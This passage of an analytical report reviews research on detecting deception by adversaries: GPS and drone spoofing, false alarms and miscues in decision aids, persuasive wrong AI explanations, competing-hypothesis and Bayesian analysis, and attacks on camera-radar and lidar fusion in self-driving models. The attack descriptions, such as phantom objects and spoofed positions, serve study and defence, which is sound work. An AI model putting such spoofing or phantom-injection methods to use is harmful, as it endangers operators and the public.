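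Mistaking an attack for a malfunction can be safe for a while. A pilot who thinks the GPS is broken will turn to other instruments, which is also the right response to spoofing. But an opponent may have manipulated the inputs to those instruments too. And if the pilot reports a fault, a mechanic may inspect a working receiver while nobody warns other aircraft in the area.

The study has several weaknesses. Two of the three scenarios included false airspeed readings, which GPS spoofing alone would not produce because an aircraft measures airspeed from air pressure. Durieux and colleagues left out air traffic control and all automatic alarms. They reported that experience had a significant effect on response time, but the critical value they gave does not fit a comparison of 30 people in three groups. The ten-second difference is therefore better read as a description of these pilots than as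 an established effect. A single analyst classified the pilots' errors by type of cognitive bias, and the researchers called these judgements exploratory.

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested operators who had an attack detector, called a sentinel, that could be wrong. Thirty-two Air Force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios, some with a cyber-attack and some with a sentinel alert. The researchers measured how suspicious the officers became, how long they took to respond and how desirable their responses were.

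When an attack occurred and the sentinel stayed silent, the officers still became more suspicious. They looked for more information and took longer to respond, and their decisions varied widely. The researchers rated 11 of 64 responses (17.2 percent) as less desirable and judged that 14 (21.9 percent) showed over-reliance. When the sentinel raised a false alert, 61 of 64 responses (95.3 percent) were highly desirable.

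The officers coped with false alerts better than Gontar and colleagues' pilots coped with false warnings. One possible reason is that the pilots were flying by hand, with no autopilot and nobody to ask. Another is that researchers scored the pilots only on whether they made one turn too early, while the officers could respond acceptably in more than one way. Together, the two experiments suggest that how much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on what the operator has to stop doing to investigate it.

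Gay and colleagues also found that more suspicious officers performed worse. This doesn't prove that suspicion harmed their decisions, because a hard case, such as an attack with no alert, can make people both more suspicious and more likely to err. An alert alone did not raise suspicion, but an attack together with an alert did, so the officers' suspicion partly followed the evidence. To test whether suspicion itself harms decisions, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group of officers more suspicious and then give all the officers the same scenario.

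### Alarms and explanations that point the wrong way

An operator can recognise that an alarm is false and still make a mistake because of it. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional airport security screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around possible bombs. It marked 75 percent of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms in 534 images.

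The researchers split the screeners into three groups by where the false alarms fell. One group saw them only on bags with nothing forbidden inside. Another saw them only on bags that contained a gun or a knife elsewhere in the picture, an error called a miscue. The third saw equal numbers of both. Screeners in the two groups with miscues found fewer knives, a difference of about 8 percent. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to see, and bomb detection did not differ reliably between the groups.

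Over-reliance on the detector doesn't fully explain the missed knives. The screeners rejected most false alarms and followed correct alarms much more often than false ones. Their trust ratings were low, at about 3 out of 7, and almost the same in all three groups. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a screener who has dealt with the red frame may stop searching the rest of the picture. The group with mixed errors saw miscues on only eight of the 32 knife images, half as many as the group with miscues alone, but found no more knives. Uncertainty about what a frame meant may therefore have caused some of the misses.

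These were simulated equipment errors, and no opponent chose where the frames appeared. A deliberate miscue could do more damage because an opponent could place it where it distracts most. At the river, an aid might flag a bridging vehicle in the west. An officer who correctly dismisses it as a dummy and moves on to the next image could miss real rafts at the edge of the picture. Nearly a quarter of the bags in the experiment contained a forbidden item, compared with about 2 to 4 percent at airports, where most of those items are tests. The researchers expect miscues to do more harm when real targets are rarer. They recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, whatever the first screener thinks.

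A written explanation can also draw attention away from a mistake. Fan and colleagues attached persuasive explanations to wrong answers in an experiment with 205 people, each of whom saw 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Overall, people trusted the wrong answers about 0.37 points less than the right ones on a scale from 1 to 7, so they noticed some errors. How well they told wrong answers from right ones depended on the question.

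| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People trusted wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions and on questions about medicine and business. They had little way to check a medical claim, but could follow a mathematical argument and see where it failed. An intelligence officer's questions about the enemy are often more like the medical ones, because the answer depends on facts that the officer can't work out from the explanation.

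The most persuasive explanations tended to cite sources, statistics or equations in a neutral tone. Flattery and expressions of sympathy usually worked less well. The exact ranking of styles is less certain, because the researchers compared 126 combinations with only about 65 ratings each. But the general pattern means an officer can't treat a professional tone as a sign that the content is sound.

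Average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 during the session, which Fan and colleagues interpret as a gradual effect of repeated exposure to misleading explanations. The average alone does not show whether participants became better at spotting wrong answers or rated everything lower. Participants also rated their trust instead of making decisions with consequences. They were not specialists in the subjects, so trained staff might do better in their own field.

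### Comparing a drone's camera with the map

In one group of experiments, operators could check the data against a source that the simulated attacker did not control. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, describes a simulator in which one person supervises several drones. A map shows each drone's reported position, which may be false if an attacker has spoofed its GPS. The drone's camera shows the ground beneath its true position. When the system prompted a check, the operator turned on the camera, compared the view with the map and reported whether the two matched.

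Thirty-six participants made 641 checks during one high-workload and one low-workload mission. They compared road patterns in 59 percent of the checks, terrain in 24 percent and landmarks in 17 percent. Their error rate was 15.0 percent with roads, 20.4 percent with terrain and 19.3 percent with landmarks, or about 17 percent overall. The lower rate with roads may be due to chance, or to the kinds of places where participants could see roads. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two main strategies from the participants' actions and found no significant difference in how often they led to a correct answer.

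*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) reported that in 65 percent of the sessions, participants detected more than 80 percent of the attacks. However, 17 percent of participants lost at least one drone because they made an incorrect judgement. All three papers come from the same team, use the same simulator and may describe a single experiment, so they are not independent evidence.

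The detection rates are much higher than the 25 percent that Biros and colleagues reported for manipulated records. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a false figure in a database can look exactly like a true one, whereas a false position usually means the map and the camera view don't match. Participants also received instructions from the system on when to check and what to compare.

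One reported mismatch is weak evidence of spoofing when spoofing is rare. If operators are wrong 17 percent of the time, whether the position is true or false, and one drone in 20 is being spoofed, only about 20 percent of the mismatches they report will involve spoofing. How well the check works also depends on the landscape. If the true and reported positions are both in open farmland, the camera view may fit either, and an opponent may be able to choose such a place.

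### What improves discrimination

A general warning can't by itself help an officer tell good advice from bad, because it applies equally to every item on the screen. But if the enemy is manipulating more of the inputs than usual, a warning based on good intelligence justifies accepting less advice. If the warning is mistaken, the officer rejects good advice and gains nothing.

A specific warning helps the officer more than a general one. Suppose the headquarters has ten sources and the enemy has corrupted one. After a general warning, each source has a 10 percent chance of being the false one, and the officer can be sure of excluding it only by discarding all ten. If the warning names a source and is right 80 percent of the time, each of the other nine has only about a 2 percent chance of being false. The officer can set the named source aside and keep using the rest. The pilots in the study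 by Gontar and colleagues said afterwards that they had wanted to know which components the attack affected. The researchers recommended alarms that identify the affected system and show how certain the threat is, but they did not test one.

Knowledge of the subject also seems to help. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the main difference between people who relied on their own knowledge and people who relied on the explanation was that the first group trusted right answers more. That group may have used their own knowledge mostly on questions they found easy, so this doesn't prove that teaching people more would have the same effect. It does suggest that trainers should check whether people trust sound advice more, as well as whether they reject bad advice more often.

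Operators also need time to use what they know. In Daly's experiment, busy participants used the aid more than the others did, even though they trusted it no more. A headquarters that expects an attack could assign a second officer to the few predictions that the reserve depends on, instead of asking one officer to be more careful with all of them.

Training exercises often include only staged attacks, because trainers want people to notice attacks. An officer who rejected every report in such an exercise would get a perfect score. To measure how well officers can tell altered reports from unaltered ones, trainers should include both and count how often officers accept the altered reports or reject the unaltered ones. They should also tell the officers afterwards which reports were altered.

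## Detecting deception by comparing hypotheses

An officer who suspects that the enemy staged some of the evidence has to test that suspicion against other explanations. The officer can start by looking for details that don't fit the apparent story, or by listing every plausible story and comparing how well each predicts the evidence.

### Details that do not fit

A deceiver must hide something real, show something false, or both. Either can leave an incongruity, a detail that is out of place. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) describes the traces that different tactics leave. A hidden unit leaves a gap where observers would expect it. An imitation often has too many of some signs and too few of others, and an invented unit may have no history or look convincing on only one kind of sensor. At the river, the officer might notice fifty tanks with no fuel trucks, or busy radio traffic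 from a brigade that nobody saw arrive.

Stech and Elsässer drew on two earlier bodies of work. Barton Whaley and his co-author Busby identified ways of collecting data that reveal such anomalies. R. V. Jones, who led British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, advised examining an anomaly through several channels and at both higher and lower resolution, and comparing its variation as well as its average with normal records. Suppose the road to the eastern crossing usually carries 20 trucks a night, with a standard deviation of 8. Over ten nights the drones again count 20 on average, but with a standard deviation of only 2. If nightly counts are independent and follow a bell curve, ordinary traffic would be this regular less than once in 10,000 such periods. The enemy may be running the trucks for show, although a new timetable could also make the counts this regular.

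Because most incongruities have innocent explanations, Stech and Elsässer separated local from global deception. They used "local" broadly, for a problem with one source, such as a broken sensor, fog over a target or an informant who invents a story for money. Global deception is the enemy's coordinated plan. An analyst can't tell from a single picture whether fog or a smokescreen hid the target, or from a single report whether an informant is greedy or working for the enemy. But a coordinated plan should distort many events and sources in the same direction over time, while unrelated faults should not. This test can mislead, since a week of bad weather also affects many sensors at once.

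Stech and Elsässer listed four errors that keep analysts from detecting deception and matched each with a remedy. They organised the remedies using a model of how auditors detect fraud, which Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues presented in *Detecting Deception* (2001).

| Error | Example at the river | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an anomaly or dismissing it too soon | Nobody notices that the eastern tanks have left no tracks | Whaley and Busby's collection methods |
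| Blaming an anomaly on a fault or gap in collection | An analyst assumes the camera was too blurred to show tracks | R. V. Jones's checks through other channels |
| Failing to connect an anomaly with deception | An analyst records the missing tracks as odd and moves on | Heuer's comparison of hypotheses |
| Failing to test the deception hypothesis against all the evidence and the enemy's aims | An analyst suspects dummies but never asks what the enemy would gain from them | Johnson and colleagues' model |

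### Heuer's competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, usually called ACH, at the CIA in the 1970s. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) lists its eight steps. The analyst identifies the possible hypotheses, collects evidence and arguments for and against each, and draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst then deletes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, uses the rest to try to disprove each one, and treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most probable. Finally, the analyst checks how much the result depends on a few critical pieces of evidence, reports the conclusion, and names future events that would call it into question.

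The matrix is meant to stop people from settling on the first explanation that fits. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the procedure "surprisingly effective" and proven. Stech and Elsässer worried that it could make analysts easier to deceive, because it lets them judge how strongly the evidence suggests a hypothesis without considering how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false.

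In their example, krypton gas is detected in a Middle Eastern country. They describe the gas as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an analyst might infer a nuclear weapons programme. (Krypton is actually a sign of reprocessing used reactor fuel, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, and a government could release some deliberately to frighten its neighbours. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20 percent chance of a programme, and a programme would produce detectable krypton 90 percent of the time. If krypton appeared in only 5 percent of countries without a programme, detecting it would raise the chance to 82 percent. If pipeline testing raised that 5 percent to 60 percent, detecting krypton would raise the chance of a programme only to 27 percent.

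Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, criticised the step in which analysts delete weak evidence. An opponent will probably concentrate on faking or hiding the strong indicators, so the remaining signs of deception may be small ones that the opponent finds hard to control. Suppose the officer finds four such signs in the east, including undisturbed undergrowth and a lack of new telephone cable, each 1.5 times as likely if the armour is fake as if it is real. An analyst might delete each sign as uninformative, but if the four are independent, together they favour deception by about five to one.

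### Stech and Elsässer's method

Stech and Elsässer modified ACH to require analysts to include deception among the hypotheses. For each piece of evidence, analysts must also estimate how likely it is if a hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Two prototype programs automate parts of the work.

One program handles battlefield questions such as the river crossing. The user enters the enemy's possible goals, and the program generates plans that could achieve them. It then converts the plans into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which probabilities link plans to the events they would cause. For every event that someone might observe, the program calculates

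P(event | hypothesis) ÷ P(event | not hypothesis)

An event with a ratio near 1 can't help decide the question, however striking it looks. Events with ratios far from 1, in either direction, are worth looking for. The enemy would need to hide events that reveal its real plan, and might fake events that strongly suggest another. The list also includes events whose absence is informative, which people tend to overlook.

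The other program handles broader questions, such as whether a country has a nuclear weapons programme. Analysts supply the hypotheses, and the program adds one called "Other" so that the list covers every possibility. The analysts then estimate both probabilities for every combination of evidence and hypothesis, which is the slowest step. The programs therefore organise judgements that people still have to make.

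### The test case: Midway, 1942

In June 1942 the Japanese navy set out to invade Midway, an atoll in the central Pacific, and destroy the American fleet. American codebreakers had reconstructed more than 90 percent of the plan. False radio traffic suggested that the American aircraft carriers were still in the south-west Pacific, but they were waiting near Midway, where they sank four Japanese carriers.

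Japanese planners had raised the possibility of an ambush in their own exercises. But according to Stech and Elsässer, the planners considered their hypotheses one at a time and never compared all of them with all the evidence. The evidence included several incongruities. Radio intercepts placed the American carriers in the south-west Pacific, but they had no obvious task there and nobody had sighted them in the area since 17 May. The Americans had also shot down the aircraft sent to observe Midway and extended their own patrols from 500 to 700 miles.

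Stech and Elsässer put the evidence into a Bayesian network, with starting probabilities they described as notional. The table shows how the estimates would have changed as evidence accumulated.

| Hypothesis about the American fleet | Start | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then sails to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Surprised, and does not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
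| Not surprised, and waits in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The final figure of 98 percent suggests much more certainty than the evidence behind it. Stech and Elsässer also counted the evidence using their modified method. Of 18 items, nine favoured an ambush and seven opposed it, while eight favoured the Japanese navy's preferred hypothesis and nine opposed it. The 98 percent therefore depends heavily on the probabilities they assigned and on how the network combined them. Given the starting values, the evidence as a whole had to favour an ambush over the preferred hypothesis by about 380 to one to produce that figure. Eighteen independent items could do this if each favoured an ambush by only 1.4 to one. But if those items reflected just six separate facts, the two hypotheses would end up about equally likely.

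Stech and Elsässer also knew how the battle ended when they chose the probabilities. Their Midway example shows that the method can arrange known evidence so that the possibility of an ambush is hard to ignore. It doesn't show how often analysts would detect a deception in advance, or how often they would predict an ambush that never came. A fair test would use analysts who didn't know the outcomes and would include operations in which the enemy planned no deception.

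### The calculation at the river

Before new evidence arrives, the officer at the river considers three hypotheses. The enemy will cross in the east (50 percent), cross in the west without staging anything (35 percent), or cross in the west and stage a false force in the east (15 percent). The aid then reports armour in the east. The officer judges that such a report has a probability of 0.8 if the enemy will cross in the east, 0.1 if it will cross in the west without deception, and 0.9 if it is staging a false force. With several hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis Hᵢ after evidence E as

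P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)]

The officer next checks for supply movements in the east and finds none. The probability of finding none is 0.1 for a real eastern crossing, 0.8 for a western crossing without deception and 0.7 for a western crossing with deception. The table shows the results of both steps for 10,000 imaginary cases.

| Hypothesis | At the start | Aid reports armour in the east | No supply movements there either |
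|---|---|---|---|
| East | 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 (70%) | 400 (25%) |
| West, no deception | 3,500 (35%) | 350 (6%) | 280 (17%) |
| West, with deception | 1,500 (15%) | 1,350 (24%) | 945 (58%) |

An officer who considered only "east" and "west" might have started with them equally likely, and put the probability of armour appearing in the east at 0.8 for an eastern crossing and 0.1 for a western one. After the aid's report, that officer would have put east at 89 percent. This is too high because the 0.1 leaves out the false forces. If the enemy stages a false force in 15 of every 50 western crossings, armour will appear in the east in 34 percent of western crossings, not 10 percent. Using 0.34 brings the two-hypothesis answer back to 70 percent.

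Multiplying the probabilities for armour and supplies assumes that they are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once the officer knows which hypothesis is true, seeing armour does not change the chance of seeing supply trucks. This assumption would be wrong if an enemy preparing to cross in the east tended to reveal its armour only after it had finished moving supplies. The chance of finding no trucks, given visible armour and a real eastern crossing, might then be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The probability of an eastern crossing would be 57 percent and that of deception 33 percent, reversing the conclusion.

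More sightings of armour would not have helped much. After two more independent sightings with the same probabilities, the probability of an eastern crossing would still be 70 percent, and that of deception 30 percent. The sightings nearly rule out a western crossing without deception, but they can't distinguish real tanks from dummies, because the enemy can put dummies where drones will find them. Supply traffic can distinguish them, because to fake it the enemy would have to send trucks, fuel and drivers to the east when it needs them in the west.

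The officer should therefore weigh each clue by how hard it would be for this particular enemy to fake. If the enemy had enough spare trucks to imitate supply traffic easily, the chance of finding no traffic during a staged display might be 0.1 instead of 0.7. With the same empty roads, the probability of deception would then be only 17 percent.

### Acts that change the world and signals that announce a change

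*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, by Fritzen, Forney and colleagues (2026), builds a related distinction into an automated planner. It begins with the party game Mafia, in which some players secretly belong to a hostile team, the mafia. One player, the Detective, can learn whether another player is in the mafia. Anyone can claim to be the Detective, but the claim doesn't change anyone's role. A program that has only learned that confident claimants often tell the truth could accept a liar's claim, whereas one with a causal model can represent the different reasons that players in different roles have for making it.

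Their model is a network of causes and effects in which players, each with their own goals, can make three kinds of move. An act changes a variable in the world, an investigation reveals a variable's value, and misinformation changes what other players will find if they investigate that variable. At the river, moving a real brigade east is an act, sending up a drone is an investigation, and setting out inflatable tanks is misinformation. The tanks change what the drone reports but do not create a brigade that could cross.

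The planner builds a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and the results. It works backward from the end of each branch, averaging over uncertain results and choosing the move with the highest expected value. Because it keeps a separate record of what each player has learned, it can account for what an opponent would gain by planting a false value. Fritzen and colleagues assume by default that opponents pursue their own goals, whereas many game-playing programs assume that opponents want to do the most harm.

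In this model, an officer who checks a falsified variable again gets the same false value. The officer would do better to investigate a consequence that the enemy can't falsify. For example, a real brigade uses fuel every day, so the fuel depots behind it should show a change that inflatable tanks would not cause.

The boundary between acts and misinformation is less clear in practice. In 1944 the Allies dropped real bombs on the Pas-de-Calais, and in 1973 Egypt moved real equipment to the canal for exercises. Both actions changed the physical situation and also misled observers about what would happen next. A planner for such cases would need to treat the opponent's intention as a hidden variable too, because a real movement may not reveal what the opponent plans to do.

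Fritzen and colleagues reported no experiments and acknowledged that the tree grows exponentially. With ten possible moves at each turn, eight turns produce 100 million sequences. They suggested limiting how far ahead the planner looks, or using it only for broad choices such as whether to bluff. The tree is a way of describing the problem, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

### Can a deception hypothesis explain anything?

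Heuer warned that almost any fact can seem part of the plot, and his own matrix can worsen this problem. In the river example, if there is no deception, the report of armour counts against a western crossing and the missing supplies count against an eastern one. Nothing counts against deception, so Heuer's rule ranks it first however rare it is. If the enemy staged a display in only 1 percent of cases instead of 15 percent, the matrix would still rank deception first, but Bayes' rule would give it a probability of about 7 percent.

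Evidence can count against a deception hypothesis when the hypothesis assigns a probability to each observation. If a staged display has a 70 percent chance of leaving the supply roads empty, it has only a 30 percent chance of showing traffic on them. If the officer had seen supply trucks after the report of armour, the probability of deception would have fallen from 24 to 10 percent, and the probability of the east hypothesis would have risen to 88 percent.

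The enemy might have faked the trucks as well, but that hypothesis is narrower, so it starts with only part of the original 15 percent. If one staged display in ten included a convincing supply operation, the hypothesis would start at 1.5 percent. Even if such an operation produced the sightings of armour and trucks 90 percent of the time each, the probability that the enemy had faked both would rise to only about 3 percent.

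This protection works only if the officer writes down the probabilities before looking at the evidence. Someone who chooses them afterwards can make any hypothesis look the most likely. The list of hypotheses may also be incomplete. Stech and Elsässer described a "double play", in which a deceiver makes the truth look suspicious so that the target rejects it. An enemy crossing in the east could set out a few clumsy dummies among its real tanks, hoping the officer will notice them and expect the crossing in the west. Clumsy dummies are cheap to make, so finding them should count for much less than finding empty supply roads.

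Suspicion can also make people reason worse when outcomes are uncertain but nobody is deceiving them. Schul, Mayo and colleagues (2007) found that people who blamed deception for uncertain outcomes were less likely to adopt the best prediction strategy than people who blamed chance. The difference disappeared when the researchers kept participants from dwelling on the outcomes. This suggests that suspicious people may look for elaborate patterns where a simple rule would do better.

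### Controlled tests of the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of training in ACH and instructions to use it. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as the man's language, with the probability of each clue in each tribe. Bayes' rule gave the correct tribe a probability of 46 percent and the next most likely tribe 31 percent.

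| Result | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

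Training changed how analysts worked but did not make them noticeably more accurate. The groups were small, so the results don't rule out a gain or loss in accuracy of about 25 percentage points. The clearest drawback was neglect of the base rates, which matter greatly when deception is one of the hypotheses. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) had already examined the analysts' probability estimates from the same experiment. The ACH group's estimates were less coherent and marginally less accurate.

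Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, so a defender of ACH could argue that the experiment tested a misapplied version. The result is still useful for deciding whether to require ACH, because a headquarters that adopts it will get the version its analysts use after training.

Critics could also object that the task was artificial. Dhami and colleagues replied that real problems are messier, with missing, ambiguous and sometimes deliberately misleading information, and that they saw no reason why a method that fails on a simple task would work on a harder one. That reply is weaker for deception than for ordinary analysis. Participants read that the man had taken a truth serum and that his information was accurate, and they received all four hypotheses. ACH might help mainly by reminding analysts to consider a deception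 hypothesis they would otherwise miss, and this experiment could not have shown that benefit.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, made the evidence more realistic by using vague terms such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge two hypotheses about a suspect in each of six cases. ACH gave no advantage on several tests of coherence, such as whether the probabilities of two opposite hypotheses added up to 100 percent. The participants were not professional analysts, and the experiment did not include evidence staged by an opponent. It also could not measure accuracy directly, because the cases had no known correct answers.

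Karvetski and Mandel described another experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency. At the river, one false navigation signal could fill several rows of the matrix and look like several separate reasons to expect a western crossing.

Some accounts of ACH are more favourable. The Federation of American Scientists cites a January 2000 comparison in which Robert Folker of the US Air Force found that ACH offered significant advantages over less formal approaches. Niemoczynski accepts the negative result of Dhami and colleagues but blames the logic of eliminating hypotheses for it. He proposes instead scoring how well each hypothesis explains the evidence as a whole. That could be risky against an opponent, because a good deception is designed to make the false story the best explanation.

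None of these experiments tested Stech and Elsässer's modified version, so they are not direct evidence against it, but they give reason to doubt that filling in a matrix is enough. Training in probability may be more useful. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite, only 53 percent of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training with diagrams that divide up imaginary cases, like the table of 10,000 above, 83 percent did. The analysts became more consistent, but this doesn't show that their original estimates were right.

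### Auditors and rare deception

Auditors are supposed to find fraud but seldom encounter it. Johnson and colleagues asked 24 auditors, all partners in international accounting firms, to review four cases describing real companies. The auditors did not know that the companies had committed financial fraud. Many failed to detect it, while a few succeeded consistently. The researchers attributed success to the habit of interpreting inconsistencies in light of what a deceiver would want and could do. For example, an auditor who finds unusually high stock levels would ask whether managers gain by overstating them, as well as whether someone made a mistake.

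Johnson and colleagues built a computer model that used this strategy, and it detected the fraud in every case. They then changed the model to include each auditor's errors, and the altered versions accounted for 84 of the 96 individual results. Because they had fitted these versions to those errors, the close match only moderately supports the theory. A stronger test would be to predict how the same auditors handle new companies.

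All four companies had committed fraud, so the experiment also couldn't show how often the successful auditors would have accused an honest one. This matters because fraud is uncommon, and *Detecting Infrequent Deception* showed that, in lie-detector screening, finding rare deception requires extraordinarily high accuracy.

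## Independent sources, probes and random checks

An auditor who doubts a company's accounts can ask its bank for a statement. Similarly, the officer at the river can look for evidence that the enemy has not shaped, or do something that makes the enemy reveal the truth. Nobody has time to check every prediction this way, so headquarters has to decide how often to do it.

### What a second source adds

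Suppose the headquarters watches the eastern crossing through drone photographs, radar and intercepted radio signals. The enemy tries to fake all three channels and succeeds with each 30 percent of the time. If those successes are independent, the enemy fakes all three in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, of cases.

Now suppose that all three channels also depend on satellite navigation, and that the enemy manages to spoof it 20 percent of the time, which makes all three wrong together. The chance that all three are false becomes

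0.2 + (0.8 × 0.027) = 0.222

or about 22 percent. A fourth channel that uses the same navigation signal would reduce this only to 21 percent. If the headquarters instead located one of the three by landmarks, the figure would fall to about 8 percent, because the enemy would have to fake that channel separately.

The enemy may not need to fake all three channels. If the officer follows the majority, faking two is enough, and the enemy would manage that 22 percent of the time even if the channels shared no signal. If the officer moves the reserve only when all three agree, an enemy who wants the reserve to stay where it is needs to fake only one, and would succeed 66 percent of the time.

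### Finding what the channels share

To find shared dependencies, the headquarters can trace each channel back to whatever supplies its position and to whoever interprets it.

| Channel | Source of the position | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Drone photographs | Satellite navigation | The aid's image model |
| Drone radar | Satellite navigation | The aid's tracking software |
| Radio intercepts | Direction-finding trucks that locate themselves by satellite navigation | A signals analyst |
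| Scout on a hill | Landmarks on a paper map | The scout |
| Officer reviewing the prediction | The aid's map | The officer, using the aid's labels |

The table should have separate columns for clocks, data links, databases and suppliers. The headquarters can then test it in an exercise by feeding its own equipment a false position and noting which displays change.

Many systems on an airliner depend on GPS. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) lists the flight management system, the clock, the ground-proximity warning, the weather radar and the data link to controllers among the systems that false GPS signals disturb. In the Boeing presentation *GNSS RFI*, Murphy (2026) explains that some of these systems compare GPS with other sensors. But engineers designed those comparisons to catch signal failures, and Murphy says their effectiveness against spoofing has not been quantified.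 Many functions use GPS time and date without any such comparison.

Boeing's monitoring software recorded GPS interference on 90,532 of 305,510 flights, about 30 percent, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025. Most of the affected flights lost the signal, which a crew can notice. Another 19 percent had position errors, and 9 percent had date or time errors. Receivers recovered before landing from 94 percent of signal losses but only 77 percent of date or time errors. OPSGROUP warns that a receiver that has stored false satellite data may produce wrong positions hours after it appears to recover, so two readings from the same receiver at different times are not independent.

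Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can provide a more independent check. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of spoofing and defences against it, explains that false satellite signals don't affect these sensors, so a disagreement between the inertial and satellite data can expose an attack. The quality of the sensors limits the method, especially in phones. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put the estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. An attacker who shifts the false position more slowly than the inertial estimate drifts may escape notice. Many aircraft use GPS to correct their inertial systems, which removes some of the independence. OPSGROUP lists these hybrid systems among those that spoofing affects.

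The last row of the table is easy to overlook because a human reviewer looks like a separate safeguard. On the day of the offensive, the aid is right 61 percent of the time. A reviewer who sees only the aid's map might approve 90 percent of the right predictions and 90 percent of the wrong ones, so the approved predictions are still right 61 percent of the time. If the reviewer also has the scout's reports, and approves 90 percent of the right predictions but only 40 percent of the wrong ones, 78 percent of the approved predictions are right.

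### When combining sensors fails

Designers of self-driving cars combine cameras with radar or laser sensors (lidar), partly so that one sensor can make up for another's errors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They altered recordings of real drives, degrading either the camera images or the radar data but never both. The table shows how adding the strongest vertical motion blur to the images, or removing 70 percent of the radar points, affected four of the models.

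| Model | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection precision | −25% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection precision | −25% | −3% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +412% | +3% |
| DORN | Distance error | +333% | +2% |

Other radar attacks, such as adding false points or corrupting the measured distances, raised the average distance error by at most 21 percent. The table shows that an intact radar did not prevent large errors when the camera image was poor. It doesn't show which sensor is easier to attack, because the strengths of a camera blur and a radar attack aren't directly comparable.

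Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how heavily the models rely on the camera. The object detectors commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This protects them from false radar points, but it could also make them discard true radar returns from a vehicle that the camera missed. The radar therefore seems robust partly because it has little influence. To measure how much the radar protects the models, researchers would need to apply the same blur to models that use only the camera.

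Fusion can also fail when both sensors report the same false object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted a false car or pedestrian into 400 recorded street scenes, adding a picture to the camera image and matching points to the lidar data. The model detected the false object in 342 scenes (85.5 percent). They edited data files rather than building attack hardware, so the result applies only if an attacker can produce both signals in the right place and within a fraction of a second of each other. The attack may have worked mainly because the lidar data were convincing, since the detector they name, PointPillars, normally uses lidar alone. Without a test of the false lidar points on their own, it is unclear how much the matching picture contributed.

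*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, found that researchers have studied attacks on single sensors well but attacks on sensor fusion itself relatively little. The existing results still support comparing the sensors before combining them. If two channels place a column of vehicles at the eastern crossing and a third places it 3 kilometres west, their average is a point 1 kilometre west of the crossing, where no channel reports anything. A system that displays the disagreement gives the officer a reason to investigate. When only two channels are available and they disagree, the officer knows only that at least one is wrong. Adding a third allows two sound channels to outvote a false one, provided they don't share its weakness.

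### The radio call at Pokrovsk

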